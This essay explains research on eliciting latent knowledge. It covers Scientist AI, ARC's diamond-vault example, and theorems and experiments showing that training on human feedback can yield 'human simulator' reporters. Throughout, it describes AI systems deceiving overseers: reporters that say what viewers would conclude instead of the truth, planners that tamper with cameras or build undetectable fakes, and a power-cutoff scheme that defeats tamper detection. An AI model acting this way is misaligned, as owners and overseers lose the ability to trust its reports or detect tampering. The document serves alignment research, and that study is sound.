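The 2025 design has two components. The first, the world model, generates theories that explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, and the causal links between them. A theory's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with every extra bit in the theory's description. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore has a prior 1,024 times smaller, and has to make the data 1,024 times more probable to have the same weight.

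The second component, the inference machine, takes a question and its context and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories by weight. As an invented example, suppose a theory with weight 0.7 gives an action a 1% chance of doing harm, and a theory with weight 0.3 gives it a 50% chance. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. Ordinary training can produce a model that uses only the first theory and gives an estimate of 1%.

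There are far too many theories to average over exactly, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it largely on artificial examples generated from the theories. They compare this with Go, which has rules that fit on a page of code but takes a large network to play well. So far, researchers have tried the methods for sampling theories by weight only in narrow domains with short theories.

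*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two networks. The Predictor gives the probability of any statement in a given context, and the Explainer suggests hidden statements that might bear on it. The Predictor can answer directly or average its answers over several sets of suggestions. In the vault example, it would be both predictor and reporter, forecasting the video and answering questions about the diamond.

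### From "someone wrote it" to "it is true"

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A language model learns from it to predict that people write such things. Telling the model to make only true statements does not reliably prevent false ones, because the model has learned to predict people, and people given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes. Scientist AI would instead learn from the fact that somebody wrote the sentence, which is true whether or not AI ever surpasses humans.

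The 2026 paper describes the procedure only as a list of requirements, not as a working program. Before training, software sorts the source material into two kinds of record. Factual records contain direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society's website said so in 2025. Even "Hello!" can become usable data, as a record that someone said it.

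A system that learned only to predict such records could still become very good at predicting what people say. The design therefore requires that whenever the system has to explain why someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, alongside others such as the author's intentions. The Predictor assigns "X is true" a probability, and training adjusts the network according to how well the proposed causes account for the records. Users can then ask about X even if no factual record ever contains the answer. They write the question in the same form as a factual record, because asking what people say about X would get a different answer.

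Take a leaflet that calls a drug safe, again with invented numbers. Before reading it, the system gives the drug a 50% chance of being safe. It has learned from other leaflets that authors call a safe drug safe 90% of the time. If a drug is unsafe, 80% of authors have a financial reason to praise it, and 90% of those call it safe anyway, as do 10% of the rest. An unsafe drug therefore gets a favourable leaflet with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After one favourable leaflet, the probability that the drug is safe is

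0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.74) ≈ 0.55.

The leaflet is weak evidence because the drug would probably have received one whether or not it was safe. Now suppose the data also include a blood measurement from a trial, and that such a measurement occurs with probability 0.1 if the drug is safe and 0.6 if it is not.

| What the system has seen | Chance that the drug is safe | Chance that the next leaflet calls it safe |
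|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| One favourable leaflet | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| The leaflet and the blood measurement | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The measurement lowers the probability that the drug is safe by more than two-thirds but hardly changes the forecast of what leaflets say. When someone asks whether the drug is safe, a system that imitates text gives the forecast about leaflets (last column), while Scientist AI should give the probability that the drug is safe (middle column).

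### Why its designers expect honest answers

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior (the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data), regardless of what effects those answers might have. They give several reasons to expect honesty.

The main rule is that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Developers also may not use errors the network makes after release to choose between saved versions of it. They can use what they observe after release only as data for a later training run.

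Another reason is that each question has only one right probability, so the system cannot choose between equally good answers to suit some purpose. The exception, according to the 2025 proposal, is a question whose premises have zero probability. Every answer to such a question fits the training objective equally well, so developers would have to screen out contradictory questions. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time. Finally, a theory that contained a hidden agenda would take extra bits to describe, which would lower its prior, and would use computation that could have improved its predictions.

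These are good reasons to expect less of the manipulation that scoring rules can reward. They matter less for the human simulator, which can arise without an agenda. The argument against the human simulator is that only one answer is right, and that claim depends on what the question means inside the system.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that confident mistakes, such as an answer above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, become rare with enough training. This follows almost immediately from the proof's assumption that the system's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions people ask. The proof compares the answers only with the posterior. As the paper acknowledges, a network could therefore meet this standard while holding knowledge in its hidden layers that never reaches its answers, which is the kind of knowledge ARC's problem is about.

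### What ties the words to the world

Take the photograph plan again, with a 0.999 chance that the video will show a diamond. One system uses "the diamond is in the vault" to refer to the diamond. It gives the statement a probability of 0.05 and expects a good video with probability 0.999 whether or not the diamond is there:

0.05 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.999.

Another system uses the same words for what a viewer would conclude. It gives the statement a probability of 0.999, and expects a good video if the statement is true and a bad one if it is false:

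0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999.

Both systems forecast the same video and follow the rules of probability, and in both the Explainer includes the required statement. But the owner learns only from the first system that the diamond is probably gone.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the wrong meaning would explain everything else poorly. The statement that a compound has a certain property can explain laboratory measurements, papers in several languages, and arguments between people who disagree. If the system attached another meaning to those words, it would need a longer theory to explain each of these separately. They add that beliefs usually result from facts, so a theory that includes the facts should predict what people say better than one that begins with their beliefs.

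This is fairly persuasive for the drug. An unsafe drug harms patients, and the harm shows up in hospital records and death certificates as well as leaflets. A system that took "safe" to mean "described as safe in leaflets" would have trouble explaining deaths that contradict the leaflets. But "safe" could also mean "a careful person with all the available records would conclude that it is safe". This fits the hospital data, the translations and the arguments about as well as the intended meaning does. The two meanings differ when harm leaves no trace that such a person would recognise, and in those cases the records contain no evidence that favours either one.

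The usefulness of facts in an explanation also doesn't guarantee that they will be labelled correctly. A good theory of the vault may well have one variable for the diamond's location and another for the viewer's conclusion, and the statement "the diamond is in the vault" could be linked to either. If the link to the viewer's conclusion took ten fewer bits to write down, the preference for short theories would favour it by 1,024 to one.

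Factual records could help to fix the meaning, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. A camera frame is a measurement, while a caption reading "the diamond is in the vault" is a person's claim about the frame. If the sorting software files all captions as claims, the factual records will contain no statements about the diamond. If it files obvious captions as facts, it will eventually do so for a frame that shows only a photograph of the diamond, and the system will learn that the words describe what the viewer concludes. One of the paper's examples of factual wording is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is not a direct instrument reading either. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional sorting errors. They suggest checking the data and having the system give more uncertain answers, or none, where a meaning is weakly established. That would help if the errors were random, but a convincing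 photograph produces the same error every time.

The proposal also depends on being able to put the system's important knowledge into sentences. Bengio and colleagues argue that the preference for short theories should lead to concepts similar to those of human science. Where no such concepts work, a theory might have to include the settings of a specialised machine-learning model, which they regard as a last resort. They also expect that the inference machine's quick answers will often be more precise than its explanations and harder to interpret, much as a physicist can judge how water will move without being able to explain the judgement. If the knowledge about the photograph lies in those quick judgements, the Explainer may never put it into words.

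Bengio and colleagues address ARC's problem and concede that it is "not fully resolved". They reply that the system must state the hidden causes it relies on, and that training penalises an explanation whose stated probabilities do not support its conclusion. This would catch a careless rationalisation but not the second system above, because its probabilities are consistent.

### Safety without a full solution

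The 2026 paper also argues that the system can be safe even if some knowledge stays hidden. A guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large. The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite this check. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, but the paper offers informal arguments that both are small.

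Bengio and colleagues illustrate why the share might be tiny with an imagined guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail would have to make 100 wrong safety judgements to harm one user, so harming 100 users would take 10,000. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The theorem itself does not assume independence.

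Treating errors as independent works poorly for human simulators, though. Suppose the system takes "this reply harms the user" to mean "a reviewer would say that this reply harms the user". If the harm is gradual and reviewers miss it, this one misreading produces all 10,000 errors. The theorem also defines danger in terms of the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior already contains the misreading, the system can match its target perfectly and still make these errors without counting as dangerous. The paper leaves open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. LawZero's summary calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

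### What nobody has yet measured

No experiment appears to have tested the central claim, that this training makes a system answer according to hidden facts instead of what people would say about them. The argument in the 2025 proposal uses no equations, and the 2026 paper leaves empirical testing to future work. LawZero has published experiments on a different question, whether language models can recognise certain kinds of random disturbance to their own activations. If they can, they might also be able to tell when they are in training.

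Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their assumptions on an existing language model retrained on the sorted records, although the full design would not start from one. Developers could check whether the system's answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, whether it accepts both a statement and its opposite, and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone said X" on subjects where the data contain mostly claims. The last check would expose a system that merely repeats popular opinion. But a system that answers what a careful, well-informed person would conclude could pass all three, so a useful experiment would also need cases where the researchers know the truth and such a person would get it wrong.

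### The impossibility result, and the best reply

Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote LawZero's 2026 paper.

Scientist AI's defenders can reply that the theorem rules out certainty, whereas they hope to make failure improbable. Their stronger reply is that the theorem covers only training objectives that depend solely on what the developers observe. Such objectives cannot distinguish between two systems that disagree only about what the developers don't observe. Scientist AI's objective is supposed to score answers about hidden causes too, by how closely they match what the prior and the data imply. Two systems that forecast every video equally well could then receive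 different losses because they disagree about the diamond, even if no one has looked inside the vault.

That is a real difference from training on human verdicts, but the meaning of a question, which feedback cannot settle, now depends on the prior. In the vault example, a prior in which the words refer to the diamond leads to the answer 0.05, and one in which they refer to the viewer's conclusion leads to 0.999. Each prior gives a single right answer, and the developers cannot tell from the videos which one they have built. Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only minimum is the posterior, and assume that with enough data and computation the system will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question. If that assumption holds, the theorem's obstacle does not stop them, but they have assumed much of what ARC was asking for.

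## A reporter trained on human answers

Scientist AI needs a prior that gives the words of a question their intended meaning. A more ordinary plan leaves the predictor unchanged and relies on people for that meaning. People answer the questions they can judge, and developers train a reporter on those answers, hoping it will stay honest on questions nobody can judge. Christiano and colleagues treat this plan as the baseline, the first thing a developer would try.

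### From easy cases to hard ones

The developers first need cases that people can fully understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI system operate the vault. Its plans are simple enough that someone who sees the video and the list of actions can work out what happened. It may occasionally tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The labeled data then includes cases where the video shows a diamond but the right answer is "no".

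For each case, a person chooses a question with an unambiguous answer, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and answers it. The reporter answers the same question using the predictor's internal state, and training adjusts the reporter to lower a loss that is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. After training, the owner asks the reporter the same questions about the strong planner's plans, which no person can follow.

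The predictor has already inferred what happened, so translating its conclusions into human terms may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer, but the labels alone can't guarantee that it will. A reporter that answered every question correctly except in 2022, when it always answered "banana", would still have zero loss if no training case came from 2022. Christiano and colleagues set such oddities aside because they expect ordinary regularizers to remove them. The human simulator is a more serious rival because it follows one rule everywhere, and that rule describes how people produced the labels.

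### A hundred predictable mistakes

Suppose people label 10,000 questions and get 9,900 right. In the other 100, a thief has taken the diamond, but evening sun on the lens creates a glare on the pedestal that people mistake for the diamond. The predictor represents the diamond as gone, so the direct translator says it is gone and disagrees with those 100 labels. The human simulator predicts that the glare will fool people, so it says the diamond is there and agrees with every label. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the human simulator.

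The rule behind Scientist AI's prior, under which each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, gives a rough measure of this handicap. Suppose the translator allows for a 1% rate of mistakes but can't tell where they fall. It gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and each mistaken one a probability of 0.01, so the probability it gives to the whole set is

0.99^9,900 × 0.01^100 ≈ 2^−808.

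The human simulator gives the same labels a probability close to one. The rule would favor the translator only if its description were more than 808 bits shorter than the simulator's. With ten predictable mistakes instead of 100, the required difference falls to 114 bits, and with one mistake it falls to about 15. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the numbers show how quickly a few patterned mistakes can outweigh a mild preference for honest answers.

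This result depends on the mistakes following a pattern. If labellers had made the 100 mistakes by pressing the wrong key at random, neither reporter could predict them, and both would disagree with the same 100 labels.

Christiano and colleagues hope to eliminate patterned mistakes entirely. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough. But they warn that the hardest cases may need many more labels, and a billion labels would require an error rate below one in a billion. They suggest penalising an answer only if a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary choices of wording don't favour the simulator. A second AI system could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and the developers could drop any case in which the labeller then has doubts. They could also search for the few labels that have an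 unusually large effect on the reporter's answers to hard questions. In the example, this search might find the glare cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier treated such mistakes as the central problem, because he thought the best predictor of the labels would always include a model of the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues treat them as secondary. They expect cleaning the data to be easier than getting training to produce the translator from clean data. They also argue that a training method that really favours the translator would still work with a few mistakes in the data.

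### Clean labels

If the owner finds the 100 bad labels and removes them, both reporters fit the remaining 9,900 perfectly. They still differ on the 20 plans that put a photograph in front of the lens.

| Cases | Measured against | Direct translator's misses | Human simulator's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions, 100 with predictable mistakes | People's labels | 100 | 0 |
| The 9,900 questions with correct labels | People's labels | 0 | 0 |
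| 20 photograph plans | What the predictor represents | 0 | 20 |

The owner could correct the 100 labels instead of removing them, perhaps by using a scale under the pedestal. A reporter that simulated the original labellers would then get all 100 wrong, but one that simulated a person who had also read the scale would get them all right. A reporter could imitate any other better-informed evaluator in the same way.

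The Alignment Research Center turned this into a general test for entries to its contest. Whatever loss a developer proposes, the breaker may suppose that the model has learned to choose its outputs to minimise exactly that loss. The entrant must explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the method would work even if it did. In the contest announcement, the Center also says it suspects that better data will never be enough, and that the loss needs a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

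### The problem as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues turn the informal argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. Ordinary nodes stand for facts about the world, a decision node stands for the system's answer, and a utility node stands for its reward. An arrow from a node to the decision node means the system has that node's value when it answers, and an arrow to the utility node means the reward depends on the value of the node where the arrow starts.

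In the weather example, arrows run from the question and the three station readings to the answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reading the question is about and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from sunshine to the readings, but none runs from sunshine to the reward.

A variable is observable for a party if it has an arrow into that party's decision, and latent for them otherwise. The same fact can be latent for one person and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. Sometimes two parties observe the same data and only one can use it. If a drone shares its laser range readings with a person who can't interpret them, the drone will have much better estimates of the shapes around it, though the shapes are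 latent for both. ELK concerns facts that are latent for the person who asks, because the training reward can't directly depend on them.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world and another for the system's beliefs about it. An answer counts as honest if no other value is more probable under the system's own model, given what the system observes. If the weather system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, its honest answer is that the sun is shining.

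A reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one favours honesty in this sense. The expected reward equals the probability of the value the system names, so "sun" earns 0.6 on average and "fog" 0.2. But the definition ignores how probable the answer is. "The diamond is there" counts as honest whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.999, and an owner choosing between plans would want to know which. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question about probabilities would need a different definition.

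### When honest answers are true

A football referee can honestly give his best guess about whether a player was offside and still be wrong. He may lack information, as when he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and they happen to be wrong. He may also have a bad model of the world. For example, his linesmen may always be right, but he rules against them because he believes someone has bribed them.

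Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that honest answers are always true if a system has neither fault. The information condition requires the system's observations to single out one value as the most probable, with zero chance that this value is wrong, so linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it.

The other condition is that the system be robustly capable, which Friedl and colleagues define as giving the best available answers under every change in circumstances that the diagram can describe. If the weather station's wind gauge jammed and always read "no wind", while the developers checked answers against another station, a robustly capable system would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of Friedl's co-authors, had proved earlier that in almost all suitable environments, a system that comes close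 to this standard must have a nearly correct causal model. If the observations determine the true value, the correct model gives that value a probability of one. A system whose probabilities are off by at most 0.3 gives it at least 0.7, so the true value is the system's best guess.

The proof applies only when the answer can't affect the facts it describes, which excludes a forecast that causes a bank run. It also doesn't cover the vault's photograph plan, because the outcome isn't settled and the predictor gives the diamond a 0.05 chance of remaining. The honest answer to whether the diamond will remain is "no", which will be false one time in twenty, but a reward for true answers would still favour it. The theorem therefore supports the baseline wherever developers can check the facts.

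### Mistakes that a capable system learns

The next step is to add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator, which can be a person, an automatic test or another model, observes some of the variables and makes a best guess. The system gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator, and ARC's human simulator is one kind.

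In the second main example from Friedl and colleagues, a system judges whether code is correct, and an engineer evaluates its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one style of code the system assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fault and 0.8 to the engineer approving the code. The answer "correct" then earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer, "faulty", earns 0.2. This is a learnable mistake because, given what the system observes, the engineer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it is an evaluation simulator.

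If the engineer recognises every fault but enters the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random, the system should expect the verdict "faulty" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so honesty still earns the most. Similarly, the true answer would still score best if 3,000 wrong labels were scattered at random over 10,000 vault questions, but not if 100 wrong labels all fell in glare cases.

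Human errors distort a reporter's answers more easily when it gives probabilities instead of a single answer. If people misread 40% of the glare cases and nothing shows which ones, "gone" is still the best single answer. But under the squared-error rule, the reporter minimizes its expected penalty by giving a 0.6 probability that the diamond is gone, even if the predictor assigns that a probability of 1.

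Theorem 5.1 states its conclusion as certain, but it covers only systems that earn the highest possible reward in training. A reporter that disagrees with 100 out of 10,000 labels does not count as robustly capable, however well it models the vault. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a preference for the translator could outweigh a few mistakes. Experiments would be needed to show whether ordinary training would ever favor the translator despite its disagreement with 1% of the labels.

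Existing experiments suggest that a reporter trained on human answers would copy some human mistakes but not others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work in which strong language models learned from the labels of weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes without seeing the right answers, but copied others. Harris and colleagues conjecture that a model can avoid learning a mistake if the intended task is already a simpler pattern for it than the teacher's misunderstanding. They expect it to copy a mistake if a simple bad rule, such as agreeing with the user, greatly reduces the training loss.

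Their own test with politically slanted text fits the second half of this. Another AI system graded an 8-billion-parameter model as even-handed in 82.0% of paired political questions before training on slanted answers and 49.8% after. The model evidently learned the slant rather than treating it as noise. The grader was closely related to the system that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues rely on the figures only for the direction of the change.

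### Goal misgeneralisation

Suppose instead that the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code without a mistake. A system that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict both match every label in training. Both systems then label 100 new pieces in which an attacker has hidden faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The first system gets all 100 right, while the second gets them all wrong because it predicts that the engineer will call the code correct.

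Friedl and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 5.2, which assumes that the evaluator never errs in the training situations but errs in at least one other situation. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares two reward functions, one for giving the true value and the other for matching the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the same answers maximise both, so a system that always maximises the second reward gets a perfect training score. When the evaluator does make a mistake, that system gives the same wrong answer. The training method may produce any system with a perfect score, including this one.

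This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. A reporter's "goal" here means the function that its answers maximise, and need not involve desires or plans. Friedl and colleagues define an agent simply as a mapping from circumstances to ways of answering.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice than incompetence. A reporter that could not cope with unfamiliar plans might contradict itself. A human simulator faced with the photograph plan still accurately predicts what a viewer will conclude from the video, so its answers are consistent and plausible, and they match what the owner sees.

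The problem also goes beyond the design of scoring rules. An auctioneer can get bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them only by giving it to the winner. A scoring rule likewise has to reward each honest forecast. A reporter receives no reward for its answers once it is in use, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

### What the theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model of the world contains the same variables as the true one, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This removes ontology mismatch from the problem. The cell model of the Game of Life has no variable for a glider, so "the most probable value under its own model" is undefined for questions about gliders until somebody supplies a translation. The assumption weakens the reassuring theorem more than the discouraging one. Without it, good predictions might not lead to honest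 and true answers about gliders, because the model may have no such concept. But a mismatch seems unlikely to help developers distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator.

The questions must also ask for the value of a single variable, as "Is the diamond in the vault?" does. This rules out questions about causes, such as "Why does the video show a diamond?", which an owner who suspected tampering might well want to ask.

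Friedl and colleagues also idealise the evaluator. They give it a correct model of the world, so its mistakes come only from missing information, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Real labellers also misinterpret what they see, which adds to the mistakes a capable system could learn. Theorem 5.1 would therefore apply more often with a more realistic evaluator.

Theorem 5.2 depends most heavily on the assumption of indifference. A training method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given this assumption, it follows almost immediately that the method may produce the bad system. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an honest system and an evaluation simulator can both have a perfect training record.

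The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as a limit on any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But training with such feedback need not be indifferent between two systems with the same score, because the network's design, its starting point or a regularizer might reliably lead to one of them. If developers had good evidence that training led to the honest one, the theorem would not apply to them.

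### From "may" to "how often"

Suppose developers train 100 reporters on perfect labels, each from a different random starting point. Theorem 5.2 is consistent with 97 of them being direct translators and three being human simulators, and also with the reverse.

The difference would matter to someone who treats a plan as suspect after a single report of tampering. If 3% of all reporters trained this way were human simulators, five chosen at random would all be simulators about once in 40 million times. If 97% were, this would happen 86% of the time. The percentage does not follow from the theorem, and developers could measure it only on cases where they know the truth and an ordinary viewer would get it wrong.

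Harris and colleagues report a small experiment that comes close to rewarding two kinds of answer equally. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. If the rewards for accepting were spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same reward on average as rejecting it.

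Before training, the model's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) was 47.4%. After training, it averaged 47.9% over nine runs. The reward put little pressure on the model to change, so it kept accepting wrong answers about as often as before. Training was biased toward the model's starting behaviour, which did not favour honest answers here.

In a second version, each prompt also stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with this figure set to zero, which was outside the training range. The average false-positive rate fell to 21.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The nine runs differed only in their random seed, but the model learned to follow the stated figure in six of them and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

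One-digit sums are very different from the vault case, since anyone can check them and the model needs no hidden facts. The method also requires developers to know roughly how flawed their feedback is. An owner could tell the vault's reporter that the evaluator is never suggestible, but the reporter might interpret this as describing a very attentive viewer, whom the photograph would still fool. The experiment does show that the model's existing habits and chance can affect the outcome of a near-tie, so the tendencies of real training are worth measuring.

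Theorem 5.2 also does not apply if the evaluator never makes a mistake, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact of interest. Developers might instead favour the translator by penalising features of the simulator such as its size or running time.

The developers could also make the reward depend on the predictor's activations. In the diagram, the system's beliefs have no arrow into the reward because the developers can't see them. If the developers could read from the activations whether the predictor represented the diamond as gone, they could add that arrow. Two reporters with identical answers in training could then receive different rewards. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this kind of feedback. Such feedback would require a reliable way to read the activations. If the method picked up "a viewer will see a diamond" instead of "the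 diamond is there", the reward would favour the human simulator again. A capable reporter could learn that mistake as easily as it learned to follow the glare.

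## Reporters trained by better-informed evaluators

Developers can try to rule out the human simulator by using an evaluator who knows more than an ordinary viewer. A reporter that imitated the viewer would then score worse on cases that only the better evaluator labels correctly. But as with the scale under the pedestal, a reporter can imitate the better evaluator instead. Christiano and colleagues examine several such evaluators.

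The strategy begins with a trusted person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond "gone", so the direct translator gets the case right and a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong.

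But another reporter could simulate a more patient observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would be wrong only where the predictor itself had missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator would be wrong there too, so training would not favor the translator. Later, the strong planner might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about. That isn't one of the 100 weaknesses the observer checks, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

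### Extra sensors

The owner could keep the scale secret, showing its readings to the labellers without asking the predictor to forecast them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the reporter could learn to predict those readings anyway. It might detect the scale, or infer from the owner's past habits where hidden sensors are likely to be. Even when a sensor's existence is uncertain, the reporter can work out what the reading would be and include it just in case.

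A variation is to install different sensors at random and train a model to turn a description of a sensor into its reading. The owner could then request readings from hundreds of sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in training matched a real sensor, so a reporter with a detailed model of the world may infer that the requested sensor doesn't exist and that someone has only entered an odd description in the records. Also, if the planner searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, it would have tampered with the imaginary one too, so the false reading is arguably the right answer to the owner's request.

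Sensors that are harder to tamper with would make the owner harder to fool, but the Center is interested in planners that can get past such sensors.

### Tampering that no later test reveals

The owner could also investigate after a plan has run. Another AI system might design an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to show whether the pedestal is empty. But the experiment could itself involve tampering that makes a secure vault look compromised. To reduce this risk, the owner might treat a vault as suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes a problem.

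The Alignment Research Center describes a case in which this rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo and reveal. With N = 10, the tampering takes 200 steps and exposing it takes 10, so the rule works. With N = 200, the tampering takes 2,100 steps and exposing it takes 200. An AI system could fake a problem in a sound vault in little more than 100 steps, so the vault with the most tampering would look safer than one with none.

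In the worst case, even better-informed evaluators would find no sign of tampering. In its contest rules, the Center asks entrants to allow for a vault whose camera and controls are connected only to a simulation that people find convincing. When the owner orders an X-ray, the simulation shows an X-ray machine arriving and a diamond on the machine's screen. The counterexamples post describes a physical version, in which tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with copies. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a shell cracking and produce a yolk.

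The predictor forecast all this, so the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone. But the owner will never obtain a label with that answer, because every later observation matches the human simulator's answer, however many experiments the owner pays for.

The AI system's own need for accurate information may not stop it from tampering with the sensors, because it could build others or hide the real information in fine details of an innocent-looking video. A more promising approach is to interrupt plans halfway, when the tampering is still visible, or to look for similar plans that tamper clumsily. The Center's counterexample is an AI system whose first action is to install a device that cuts the system's power unless the system's next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any altered version of the plan then does no tampering, so there is no clumsy version to find.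 This example is far-fetched, and the Center claims only that such cases are possible, without estimating their probability, so the owner of a real vault should still interrupt some plans.

### Simulated vaults

In a simulated vault, the software records where the diamond is, so developers can correctly label even a flawless fake without relying on a person's judgment. A human simulator would lose points on every such case.

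Entrants in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed training the reporter on simulations, where the correct labels are known. The contest received 197 proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the simulations would have to be very realistic and varied, or a predictor trained on them would forecast the real world worse than one trained on real video. If developers train on both, the reporter may translate honestly in the simulations but still answer as a human would about the real world. Training wouldn't penalize this, because fakes that humans can't detect are labelled correctly only in the simulations.

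Better AI might produce better simulators. But if a simulator is a trained neural network, it may have no record labeled "diamond" from which the developers could read the answer, and they would have to solve ELK for the simulator first.

### Assistants and debaters

AI assistants could help the labellers understand plans they could not follow alone. The assistants might read all the actions, test the camera's circuits, and explain that action 4,117 produces a voltage that corrupts the camera's memory. They would speed up what Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", which covers all the ordinary ways people come to understand more, from reading a book to running an experiment.

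An assistant could also mislead the people it is supposed to inform. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. If one debater argues that the diamond is safe, the other can point to action 4,117, and the first has to explain it away. In a related method, iterated amplification, assistants help a person break a question into smaller ones until the person can check each piece. "Is the diamond safe?" might become "Which actions affect the camera?" and then "What does this voltage do to a memory chip?"

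Debate does seem to help some judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser makes its case to the judge. The judges were language models, and the tasks covered code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. The judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 debating, and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating. These judges are not much weaker than the debaters, and the questions have answers that the researchers could check. A vault owner who has never heard of the transistor effect may be well below the level at which debate starts to help.

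### What assisted science can reach on the same budget

Christiano and colleagues assume that all of this works. In their counterexample, the assistants are honest and do as well as their time and computing power allow, but the reporter still fails.

The predictor learned its model of the world by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments during training, while people extend their own model by steps they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to produce the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train.

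Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation, and that a solution to ELK is allowed to add only 100 more. Gradient descent finds the transistor effect during training because knowing it helps to forecast videos. Assistants would need 5,000 units to discover the effect and teach it to people. With only 100, they find nothing wrong, and the labellers write "safe". A reporter that simulates these people and their assistants agrees with every label, while the direct translator is penalized if it correctly disagrees with one.

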